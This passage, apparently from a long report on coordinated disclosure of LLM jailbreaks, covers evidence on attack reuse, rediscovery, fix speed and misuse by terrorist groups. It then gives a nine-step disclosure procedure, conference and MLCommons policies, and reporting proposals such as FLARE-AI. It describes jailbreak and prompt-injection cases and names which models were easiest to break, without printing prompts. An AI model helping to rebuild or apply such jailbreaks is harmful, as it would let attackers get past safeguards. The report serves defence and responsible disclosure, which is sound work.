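The best measurement comes from *Tensor Trust*, a game in which players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a pretend bank account, then tried to break into one another's accounts with prompt injections. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 to see what players did with this information.

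Of the attacks that beat them, players had used 10.0% against someone else within a week. They had used 0.03% of comparable attacks that were in circulation but that they hadn't received. Exact copies made up 64% of the reused texts. Texts that players had received before first using them accounted for 8.9% of the attacks but 23.2% of the successful break-ins.

Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Among players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Of the 3,244 people who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received. If readers of jailbreak reports behave similarly, publication mainly gives active attackers better tools and turns few onlookers into attackers.

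The same information also helped defenders. When players returned within a week of a break-in, they changed their defense 78% of the time, and the success rate of similar attacks then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to attacks on other players. However, players returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. The other accounts stayed as they were, as a company's chatbot would if nobody read the company's security email.

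The game allowed attacks and awarded points for them, so it will exaggerate how often ordinary people copy attacks, and the models in it were old. Its results therefore can't justify the example's increase from 2 misuses to 30. But they give a reason to be careful with details that seem harmless. Players mostly reused attacks that the game had scored as successes, and rarely near misses. If attackers elsewhere behave the same way, printing a success rate beside a prompt makes the prompt more attractive. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe an attack's technique without showing its full text.

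Published prompts also take time to spread. "Do Anything Now" found that in 2023 they typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. A developer that blocked a prompt within two weeks would often have done so before it reached websites, but not before people watching Discord had seen it.

### Would attackers have found it anyway?

For software, the usual view is that others probably wouldn't have found the same flaw soon. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a three-month embargo is about 1.5%.

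AI may be making that figure obsolete. The number of disclosed software flaws more than doubled in 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), models searched for six flaws linked to public reports about Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The experiment gave each model the right file to search, help that an attacker wouldn't have. But a determined attacker could run many more searches.

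Even a good estimate of how often jailbreaks are rediscovered would only partly show how much publishing helps attackers, because they don't need to find the same jailbreak as the researcher. Any other that works on the same model will do. The time it takes to find one matters most, and it varies enormously.

By late 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw in one system, while another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The time needed also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

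FAR.AI's July 2026 results show a similar gap between companies. It tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques on each model, then 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

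The zeros don't mean that these models are secure. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, and UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 for single replies within hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A new attack method can quickly make test results outdated. According to CNAS, UK AISI developed a much stronger way to search for universal jailbreaks a month after testers had failed to find one for the Anthropic defense mentioned in section 1.

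Testers also define "universal" differently, so their results are hard to compare. FAR.AI applied its three-quarters threshold to 72 harmful requests in each field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the Anthropic defense, used eight questions and passed an answer if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

Despite these problems, the evidence is good enough to show that "attackers will find it anyway" is true of some models and doubtful for others. Publishing another jailbreak of Grok 4.5 saves attackers very little work, because a random search finds one so easily. Publishing a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could save them days of expert effort, and a beginner might never have found one. A published jailbreak can therefore do more damage when the developer's safeguards are better.

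### How fast fixes come and whether they last

Publicity evidently helps only when a developer is willing to act on it. The ten-minute jailbreak counts against the claim that developers fix what is public, since the flaw was publicly known and still worked. FAR.AI's results count against it even more. Most of its techniques came from papers, forums and social media, and developers had publicly described defenses that worked against them, yet two of the four companies still had models that were easy to jailbreak. Comparing Grok 4.3 with its successor, FAR.AI found that the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero in the expert's set, but the numbers for the other subjects stayed about the same or rose.

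Private reports get mixed results too. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted chat. Its discoverers notified 28 AI providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined, and several never replied. A strict three-month embargo would have ended before Microsoft's fix.

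*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports a less successful attempt, in which researchers told 67 makers of AI email tools about prompt injection flaws. When the paper came out, only 22 had acknowledged the report, and the flaws they acknowledged were still unfixed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), all six platforms acknowledged reports of leaked system prompts, but the problem remained unresolved.

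None of these flaws was a jailbreak, so they are an uncertain guide to *p*, the chance that a developer meets the deadline. But they suggest that *p* varies greatly between companies. A researcher might reasonably expect it to be higher than the example's 40% for a large developer and much lower for a small one.

Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 software security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the flaw fully. Defenses against jailbreaks can also become outdated. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on a single month of data from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week, without new human labels, kept the rate at about 0.3%. They also point out that a model's own safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

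That is the most encouraging evidence for people who want to publish, because it suggests that defenses can keep up with public jailbreaks. But the study assumed that attackers weren't trying to beat the detector, and attackers who read a detailed report on a jailbreak and its fix will try to.

Researchers have no regular public record of how long each developer takes to fix a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want somebody to publish these figures for every model, along with the number and severity of reported jailbreaks. Without them, a researcher who agrees to an embargo has to guess *p* from a few cases, such as the Fable 5 fix that Anthropic had ready in under three weeks.

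### Documented misuse

Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, gives the most detailed account of attackers using jailbreaks, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the terrorist group Boko Haram. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* summarizes her findings. ISIS has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders how to get past safeguards. Both factions of Boko Haram have set up AI units, which use the major American chatbots and DeepSeek. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that one former fighter told Juelich that AI gives accuracy, whereas trial and error can kill.

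The study supports both sides of the argument about publication. An organization with its own instructors depends less on what researchers publish. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich describes trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". But instructors need material, and public prompts are free. They could also pass one published method to many people who would never have read a paper about it.

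The interviews have limits as evidence. ADF Magazine reports that the people Juelich interviewed were last involved with the groups in 2024. According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The methods the interviewees learned may therefore no longer work on the best-defended models. Former members can say that AI was useful to them, but it's much harder to establish which attacks would have failed without it.

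To judge publication, one would need to know how often people misused a jailbreak before and after a researcher made it public. Developers could estimate this by counting the accounts in their logs that tried the prompt each week, although they would miss attackers who reworded it or used it on private copies of open-weight models. This would replace the invented 2 and 30 in the example with real numbers, at least for one chatbot. It would also help to know what happened when researchers published only a general description. If misuse barely rose and developers fixed the jailbreak just as fast, there would be little reason to publish prompts.

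Without those data, the burden of proof should depend on what the researcher wants to reveal. The evidence gives almost no reason to hide that a safeguard failed. Publishing a working method for a well-defended model is riskier, because it could save attackers days of work and a fix may be late or incomplete. Anyone who wants to publish such a method before the developer has blocked it should be able to explain why they expect a quick fix and why privately giving the developer a deadline wouldn't achieve the same thing.

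## Deciding what to publish and when

A researcher can reveal more of a jailbreak later but can't take back what is already public. The nine steps below therefore leave publication until last. They start with the researcher's agreements, which may already rule out some later choices.

### 1. List the agreements

The list should include the terms of use for every account involved in the tests, bounty rules, NDAs, the terms of any platform that handled a report, and contracts with an employer or university. For each, the researcher should note whether it allows the testing, whether it restricts publication or warnings to other developers, and when it ends. Coauthors need to do the same. If one of them joined a bounty and signed an NDA, a joint paper that draws on what they learned there could breach it, even if the others signed nothing.

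Permission to test makes the later steps easier. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had explicit permission to attack every proprietary model they tested for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, and they released a collection of jailbreak conversations written by people. Someone who tested without permission can't undo that, but they can stop testing and ask the developer for a written assurance before sending the details (see section 3).

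Mistakes at this step tend to show up late, such as when a developer responds to a finished draft by citing a confidentiality clause the researcher clicked through months earlier.

### 2. Grade the finding

Before using one of the scales described in Section 4, the researcher should ask the model the same questions without the jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for eight open-weight models. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and to 18.65% of requests disguised with a jailbreak. The second figure alone would overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, because the models also gave many unsafe answers without them. For sexual content, the rate of unsafe answers was lower with a jailbreak (17.67%) than without one (20.31%).

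More testing makes a jailbreak's grade more reliable, but it may also break the terms of use again, produce more harmful text and get the account banned. A sensible rule is to stop once another result wouldn't change how the researcher handles the finding. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft framework gives a jailbreak the top score for scope if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without a redesign. A researcher who has shown this has no reason to test a third category.

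A jailbreak's severity is overrated if people can get the same answer from a search engine. Underrating it is harder to notice, because a researcher who tried only trivial requests may never learn that the same trick works for serious ones.

### 3. Check whether it is new

A search of papers, forums and social media will show whether somebody has already described the technique. Searching for the general class of jailbreak is safer than pasting the prompt into a search engine or another chatbot, which would give the prompt to another company.

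If the exact prompt is already circulating, a long embargo protects few people, which is a reason to shorten the embargo but not to skip notifying the developer. *ADVERSA* jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 without notifying their developers, on the grounds that its general approaches were widely known and it had found no new technical vulnerability. But the finding that those approaches still worked on these models was new. Three of the four successful attempts got the highest possible score on the first message. Notifying the developers would have taken three emails. The paper also named the approach that had worked on each model, and Bostrom calls this kind of pointer an attention hazard (see section 6).

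A known weakness can also have consequences that nobody has yet discovered. In May 2026 a researcher named Green disclosed a flaw in how AI companies handle reasoning traces, which their models write before answering. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. The paper's team then recovered 182 passwords and other credentials from traces in public datasets, and reported the problem again with this evidence. All the model providers acknowledged the second report, and the team could no longer carry out the same attacks.

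### 4. Identify every affected developer

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) calls it a major problem that people often report a flaw to only one company when it affects everyone. A researcher could test other companies' models to find out which ones need a warning, but this may break those companies' terms of use. The researcher could instead write to each developer whose model is likely to be affected and admit that the model is untested. This reaches more of the companies at risk, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If the jailbreak is dangerous, the researcher can describe the problem in the first message without including the prompt, and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

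*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how Milad Nasr's team got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data. The team reported the attack to OpenAI because it didn't work on any other company's production model that they tried. They also shared their broader findings with the makers of the other models they had studied.

The affected parties aren't always developers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, was also notified so that it could protect people whose information was exposed. For open-weight models, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends making a best effort to alert the model's maker or the platforms that host it.

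A researcher who did not notify every affected developer usually finds out on publication day, when readers reply that the prompt also works on another chatbot.

### 5. Report with a proposed date

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. Whatever the format, a jailbreak report should give the model and version, the test dates, the number of attempts and successes, and the other developers who will receive it. It should also propose a publication date and state how much the researcher plans to reveal, so the developer can object to a specific plan.

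*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* suggests giving 60 to 90 days' notice. For a chatbot on its developer's own servers, 45 days seems a better initial proposal, because software disclosure deadlines are falling to 30 days and Anthropic had a classifier ready for Amazon's jailbreak in under three weeks (see section 1). The researcher can agree to an extension if the developer shows that a fix is under way, and should publish a warning sooner if attackers are already using the jailbreak. If the jailbreak affects several developers, they need a common publication date, because the first publication exposes all of them.

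The notice period starts with the report, so a delay in reporting leaves users exposed for longer. Nasr's team found its flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and then allowed 90 days, for a total of 140 days from discovery. In early August, several other people had independently found the same exploit, and at least one had posted it on Twitter. They didn't realize that the exploit's output came from the training data. Nasr's team didn't either at first, which may explain the delay. Even so, a two-line warning in July would have given OpenAI seven more weeks to respond.

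If the developer doesn't answer within a week, the researcher should try a second channel. Continued silence is a reason to go ahead on the proposed date and report that the safeguard failed, but it doesn't make the prompt itself any safer to publish.

### 6. Choose the level of detail

Canada's industry department, ISED, says in its post *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Most readers don't need the jailbreak prompt for that, but people who build defenses or want to check the finding often do.

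Zou, Wang and colleagues took the most open approach in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In 2023 they told the companies whose chatbots they had attacked, then published their method and code in full. They argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had appeared before and that any dedicated team would have found it. They expected the added harm to be small "for the time being" because many jailbreaks were already circulating. That was a fair judgment in 2023, but it would be much harder to defend today for a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model such as Fable 5.

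In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) makes sanitized prompts, scoring rules and summary results public. Schwarz shares the full transcripts only with affected companies and, in confidence, with peer reviewers.

| Work | Whom the researchers told first | What they made public | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Companies that host the closed models | Method, code and mild examples | Their more harmful examples |
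| *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* | OpenAI, 90 days ahead, and makers of the other models | The attack and its results | Nothing announced |
| Li and colleagues | Makers of the defenses they tested | 2,912 prompts, for people who apply | The models' answers and sensitive jailbreaks |
| Schwarz | Affected companies | Sanitized prompts and summary results | Full transcripts |
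| *ADVERSA* | Nobody | Code, logs and the attacking model | Prompts and two of the five test requests |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make. *ADVERSA* withholds its prompts but lists the release of a model trained to write such prompts among its contributions. Withholding an item does little good if readers can make a similar one from what is published.

Withholding too much can also make readers distrust a paper. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, reported that harmful requests written as poems got past the safeguards of many of the 25 models they tested, with success rates above 90% for some companies' models. They left out the working prompts and printed a sanitized example instead. Readers complained online that the paper only hinted at its methods, and one thought such caution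 made even academic papers hard to trust.

The critics had a point, because outsiders can't check a success rate without the prompts, while attackers can learn what to try from the title alone. Withholding the prompts therefore hindered replication more than it hindered misuse. Printing a working poem about something harmless wouldn't have solved the problem, because readers can often swap the harmless request in a universal jailbreak for a dangerous one. It would have been better to have a second team rerun the tests in confidence and publish its own figures beside the originals.

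*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* argues for releasing code where appropriate, since attackers will find time to rebuild an attack but busy defenders may not. It asks researchers who can't release their code to consider whether to publish at all. Researchers who have found a jailbreak should often publish even without the code (see section 6).

In most cases it makes sense to release the material in stages:

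- **On the agreed date:** that the jailbreak exists, its success rate and its general class (levels 1 to 3 in section 1).
- **After a retest shows that reworded versions also fail:** the method, unless it gives access to information about weapons that could kill large numbers of people.
- **On request:** the exact prompts, for people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked.

As a further safeguard, Schwarz offers reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. If anyone changes a single character in the files, the code no longer matches, so an auditor can confirm that they are the originals. A hobbyist could publish such a code on the day of the report and later prove what the report contained. The file should include some random text, because otherwise someone could guess the prompt and check the guess by computing its code.

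### 7. Remove harmful output

A sentence such as "the model answered four of the five questions in full" usually gives readers enough detail. Screenshots are more convincing, but they are where redaction most often fails.

Suppose the researcher who jailbroke Gaslamp, the detective novel chatbot from section 1, posts a screenshot with the prompt and the murderer's name blacked out. The visible part of the reply begins, "Here is the prison's visitor list for the year after the novel ends." The redaction hides the ending of one novel, but readers can tell from the reply how the researcher disguised the question and can use the same disguise to get the endings of the others. Chat titles, file names and the model's later replies can also reveal a method.

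Placeholders have a similar weakness. Schwarz replaced file paths, system calls and similar details in harmful code with neutral labels but kept the order of the steps to show how the model had gone wrong. This is reasonable when the missing details are the hard part, but in a laboratory procedure the hard part may be the order of the steps, which placeholders leave visible.

The researcher should also check everything published with the article. Text under a black box in a PDF may still be copyable, and a code repository may keep deleted prompts in its history. Logs need particular care because a useful log records the prompt beside each answer. Li and colleagues removed the models' answers from their public collection and worked with lawyers to check it against US export controls on weapons and sensitive technology.

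A good final test is to give the draft to a trusted colleague who doesn't know the jailbreak and ask how they think it works. If they guess right, the draft reveals the method.

### 8. Retest after the fix

A researcher can check a developer's claimed fix by retesting straight away, but waiting a week or two may be better if the developer is rolling it out gradually. Either way, the researcher needs a working account and permission to retest, and should ask for both in the original report.

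A weak fix can look complete if it is tested too few times. If a jailbreak fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failed attempts in a row (see section 1).

Researchers often use an AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The automated judges that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a jailbreak that no longer worked at all would appear to succeed about 38% of the time, so a person should read at least a sample of the answers.

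The retest should include reworded versions of the prompt and the same jailbreak with a harmless request. If the model refuses the harmless request too, the developer may have trained it to recognize that jailbreak, and a different one may still work. For example, two years after the first paper on Nasr's attack, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presented two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from popular proprietary models.

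If the developer offers no fix, the researcher should go back to step 6 and reveal less than planned.

### 9. Publish with a timeline

The timeline should give the dates of discovery, each report, each reply, each fix, the retest and publication. It should also list the model versions, what the researcher is withholding and who can request it. Readers learn very little from "We followed responsible disclosure", which could mean 90 days' notice or an email sent the night before publication.

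Including dates in a paper also helps the next researcher estimate how quickly a company will act. The dates can embarrass the researcher who publishes them, as with the seven weeks that passed before Nasr reported to OpenAI, but they make the paper more useful.

A researcher can fairly send the developer a draft and ask for factual corrections. The researcher should make clear that this isn't a request for approval, unless an agreement from step 1 requires approval.

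### What conferences require

Academics also have to follow the disclosure rules of the conference that publishes their work. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, considers giving the vendor 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. It accepts longer periods only in exceptional situations. Authors may submit a paper before they have told the vendor, but the paper must explain what they have done or plan to do about disclosure.

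Since 2025, USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required every paper to discuss its ethics and comply with an open science policy. Authors share their data and code by default and must justify anything they withhold. Researchers publishing a jailbreak can meet both requirements by explaining what they withhold and offering it to reviewers in confidence.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection, and the checklist sets no notice period for jailbreaks.

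These rules often take effect too late, because many authors post a preprint months before the conference. The notice period has to end before the preprint appears, since attackers can read preprints too.

### How MLCommons disclosed its benchmark

Unlike a report of one flaw, a benchmark that ranks many companies' models shows attackers which systems are weakest. In 2025 MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, announced a policy meant to give developers a practice test and notice before it included their systems in its safety benchmark.

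The current version dates from June 18, 2026. According to Maple and colleagues, it covers notice to developers, the conditions under which developers may decline publication, and how MLCommons names the systems it leaves out. Naming these systems is useful because readers can see who refused. For example, an earlier MLCommons results page listed models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

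MLCommons' first full jailbreak benchmark, in October 2026, tested only open-weight models. Their developers could therefore decline publication only if a license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons named the models, though it had removed model names from the 2025 draft version.

| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much its safety falls under attack | Everyone |
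| Results for each type of harm and each class of jailbreak, averaged across models | Everyone |
| Each model's results for a particular type of harm or class of jailbreak | Authorized auditors and researchers |
| Exact prompts, templates, code and the list of attacks | Authorized auditors and researchers |

MLCommons judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from releasing it, because it can't take back published results. It also had reason to keep the test prompts secret, because if developers could train their models on them, scores would rise even if the models were no safer.

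The organization withheld detailed scores for individual models partly because they weren't accurate enough. It had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and its automated judges made the errors described in step 8. It decided that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error. Individual researchers could apply the same rule before naming a company's model as the easiest to jailbreak.

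For weapons that can kill large numbers of people, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to release scores for each model once they are reliable, because child safety experts said the scores would help organizations that respond to such abuse. The best level of detail depends on who can use the information as well as on how terrible the subject is.

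Outside checking is the weak point. So far, a member organization has reviewed how MLCommons carried out the attacks. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and the models tested included Google's Gemma 4. A review by someone with no stake in the results would be more convincing.

### First example: rude language

A ChatGPT user finds a prompt that makes the chatbot swear and insult them. It works in 12 of 20 attempts.

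OpenAI's usage policies forbid the repeated tests but don't set an embargo, and the user can probably publish the method. Posting the insults is riskier, because OpenAI's sharing policy requires an AI label and bars content that may offend others. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes rude language, so the user wouldn't lose a payment by publishing.

A user can responsibly post a jailbreak prompt at once if it affects only the chatbot's tone, because an embargo would protect nobody. The post should leave out insults about real people.

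The user should judge the jailbreak by its technique rather than by the joke it produced. If the prompt works by disguising the request, it might also disguise a request for malware. The user shouldn't test that without permission. They should send the prompt to OpenAI, explain the concern and publish only the general class of technique until they have an answer or a good reason to think the technique is harmless.

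### Second example: a narrow cyber jailbreak

A security consultant submits a jailbreak to Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The jailbreak gets the model to write working attack code for one kind of flaw in home routers. It succeeds in 18 of 40 attempts and fails for every other kind of attack the consultant tries. Two open-weight models on the consultant's own computer can't write the code, so the jailbreak seems to give attackers a new but narrow capability.

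The consultant proposes publishing in 45 days. Anthropic blocks the prompt after three weeks, but a retest shows two reworded versions still work. Anthropic asks for two more weeks, and the consultant agrees, though an open-ended extension would be harder to justify.

The program has no NDA. The consultant may warn other developers and may publish after coordinating the timing with the program. If their agreement covers only the publication date, the consultant can probably publish even the exact prompt.

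The responsible course is for the consultant to publish the method after the reworded versions fail, but leave out the prompt and the attack code. If the router's manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, it needs a separate report with its own embargo, which may have to be longer because router owners must install the update. Until that embargo ends, the article about Fable 5 shouldn't identify the router. Someone who thinks only about the chatbot could easily miss this and expose thousands of homes.

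### Third example: a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions

A hobbyist finds one prompt that gets Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to answer a range of questions about biological weapons. The hobbyist can't tell whether the answers are correct and shouldn't try to find out. They should stop testing, assume the finding is serious and keep only the output a report needs. In the UK, even keeping a saved chat could be a criminal offense (see section 3).

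The hobbyist should warn all three companies before applying to a bounty program, because an NDA might prevent the hobbyist from warning them later. Anthropic has a public form for such jailbreaks, but reaching OpenAI and Google will take more effort (see section 5), and the hobbyist may need help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

A hobbyist who hasn't signed an NDA can probably publish a general statement that the jailbreak exists, and the contracts don't clearly forbid publishing the method. But OpenAI's sharing policy excludes the harmful answers, and publishing them may be illegal. A hobbyist who has signed the NDA for Anthropic's model safety bounty and submitted the jailbreak there can't reveal that it exists or warn Google without consent.

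Once all three companies have blocked the jailbreak, the responsible choice for the hobbyist is to publish that it existed, how many companies it affected and how long each took to respond. The hobbyist should describe its class too vaguely to help anyone rebuild it, and should keep the method, the prompt and the answers private permanently, even if a lawyer confirms that publishing the method is allowed.

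Two of the companies might fix the problem while the third never replies. Naming the two would let readers guess the third, so the hobbyist should name none of them and take the unanswered report to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did name the models that FAR.AI had broken into cheaply, but attackers already had many ways into those (see section 6). Naming a well-defended model that has a new jailbreak is riskier, because attackers would learn where a search will succeed.

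If the hobbyist has already signed Anthropic's NDA, they should first ask Anthropic for permission to warn the other two companies. If Anthropic refuses, a private warning could still be responsible, for the reasons in section 1, but it would break the contract. The hobbyist should get legal advice before sending it, and should limit it to what the other companies need to block the jailbreak.

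## Proposals for shared reporting and oversight

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several chatbots has to report it to each developer separately. The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. As a result, many people will probably tell only one company. Several groups have proposed ways for a single report to reach everyone affected. The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the jailbreak and who would decide when to make it public.

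### FLARE-AI step by step

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source online form, on July 1, 2026. It turns a person's answers into a standard report, which the person can then send through the form to developers, coordinators and databases.

Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, and suspects that it also works on Claude. The form has eight steps, which come down to these:

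1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the form refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even submitting evidence may be a crime. For the phishing prompt the answers are no, yes and no.
2. The reporter names the affected systems, with the version and how they reached it (the website, an API or another company's product). Contact details are optional.
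3. The reporter chooses the kinds of harm the flaw could cause, then describes the jailbreak and how to reproduce it. The form asks separately about harm to individuals and to society, since a flaw that looks minor for one person may be serious at scale.
4. The form shows links to the relevant companies' policies, and the reporter picks out any that the flaw may violate.
5. The reporter states whether and when they plan to publish. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only CERT/CC's and Google's asked about publication.
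6. The reporter downloads the report and chooses who should get it. The form preselects recipients from the earlier answers, in this case OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps CERT/CC.

The form has six compulsory fields, though a thorough report can fill 30. Developers wanted more detail and researchers wanted fewer questions, so the form shows people only the questions that apply to them. Software can read the finished report, so a developer can load it into its own tracking system.

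FLARE-AI doesn't test the jailbreak on other models, so someone who has tried it only on ChatGPT still has to guess which other developers to select.

### The link to CERT/CC

A coordinator could arrange disclosure for the reporter. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Staff at CERT/CC and on a related team for AI security incidents review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models.

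However, CERT/CC may not accept a typical jailbreak. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the same institute as CERT/CC, expects her colleagues to issue CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalog. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that the catalog covers weaknesses that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of software. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files fits this definition, but the phishing prompt fits poorly because it doesn't damage OpenAI's systems.

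Cattell and colleagues found only two catalog entries for flaws in machine learning systems. But they describe a way to fool a malware detector, and CERT/CC published a note about it even though it never received a catalog number, so CERT/CC can publish without a catalog entry.

### Evaluation and early use

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations in the summer of 2025. Some security researchers used prototypes of a reporting form to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. The sessions tested whether people could use the form, and the paper leaves it to future research to test whether the form leads developers to fix flaws faster.

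At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. For other organizations, it produced the report and a list of recipients, and the reporter had to send the emails. The launch announcement gave no usage figures. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project a concrete first step but noted that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

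### Where the idea came from

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues described the results as uneven.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a process modeled on coordinated disclosure for software. Because AI systems make mistakes all the time, they argued, a single bad answer rarely deserves a report. Telling a company that its spam filter missed one email is of little use, but showing it an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. By this reasoning, a repeatable jailbreak is worth reporting.

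One proposal is to have an independent panel settle disputes between developers and the people who report flaws, because a developer can dismiss a valid report by claiming that the model's error rate is normal, and a reporter can make a normal error look damning. Organizers tried this at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where participants received a description of what the model was supposed to do, filed reports with statistical evidence, and could take disagreements to a panel.

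*Building Trust* (2024) proposed a neutral body that would give each confirmed AI safety flaw a number, like those in the software catalog. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, McIlvenny and others, came out of a 2024 workshop and called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at developers, and shared infrastructure for passing on reports.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and some of the infrastructure, but it has no panel. A developer that thinks a jailbreak is trivial can still close the report, and the reporter has nobody to appeal to unless a coordinator such as CERT/CC takes up the case.

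### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Besides narrowing their NDAs (see section 5), developers would:

- publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to tell whether a submission qualifies as severe, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals;
- accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm;
- share jailbreak data and defenses with one another.

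If a company overruled the independent expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. The company could still underrate jailbreaks, but people could see how often it did. OpenAI and Anthropic now run their biology bounties continuously, which partly meets the demand for year-round reporting channels.

In the longer term, the two propose a clearinghouse, an independent organization that would handle a jailbreak from start to finish:

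1. It checks who the submitter is and takes in the report.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a scale that all the leading developers helped write, and asks outside specialists to check dangerous answers.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. It also helps developers share fixes, for example by hosting examples for training classifiers.
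4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish, pays a bounty from money the developers provide, and adds the case to its published statistics for each model (see section 6).

Reporting a jailbreak to all developers at once prevents the fastest one from announcing its fix while the others are still reading the report, which can happen with separate emails. Paying the bounties with developers' money is riskier, because a company that disliked its statistics could threaten to withdraw. The developers should therefore commit their contributions several years ahead.

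### Government intake

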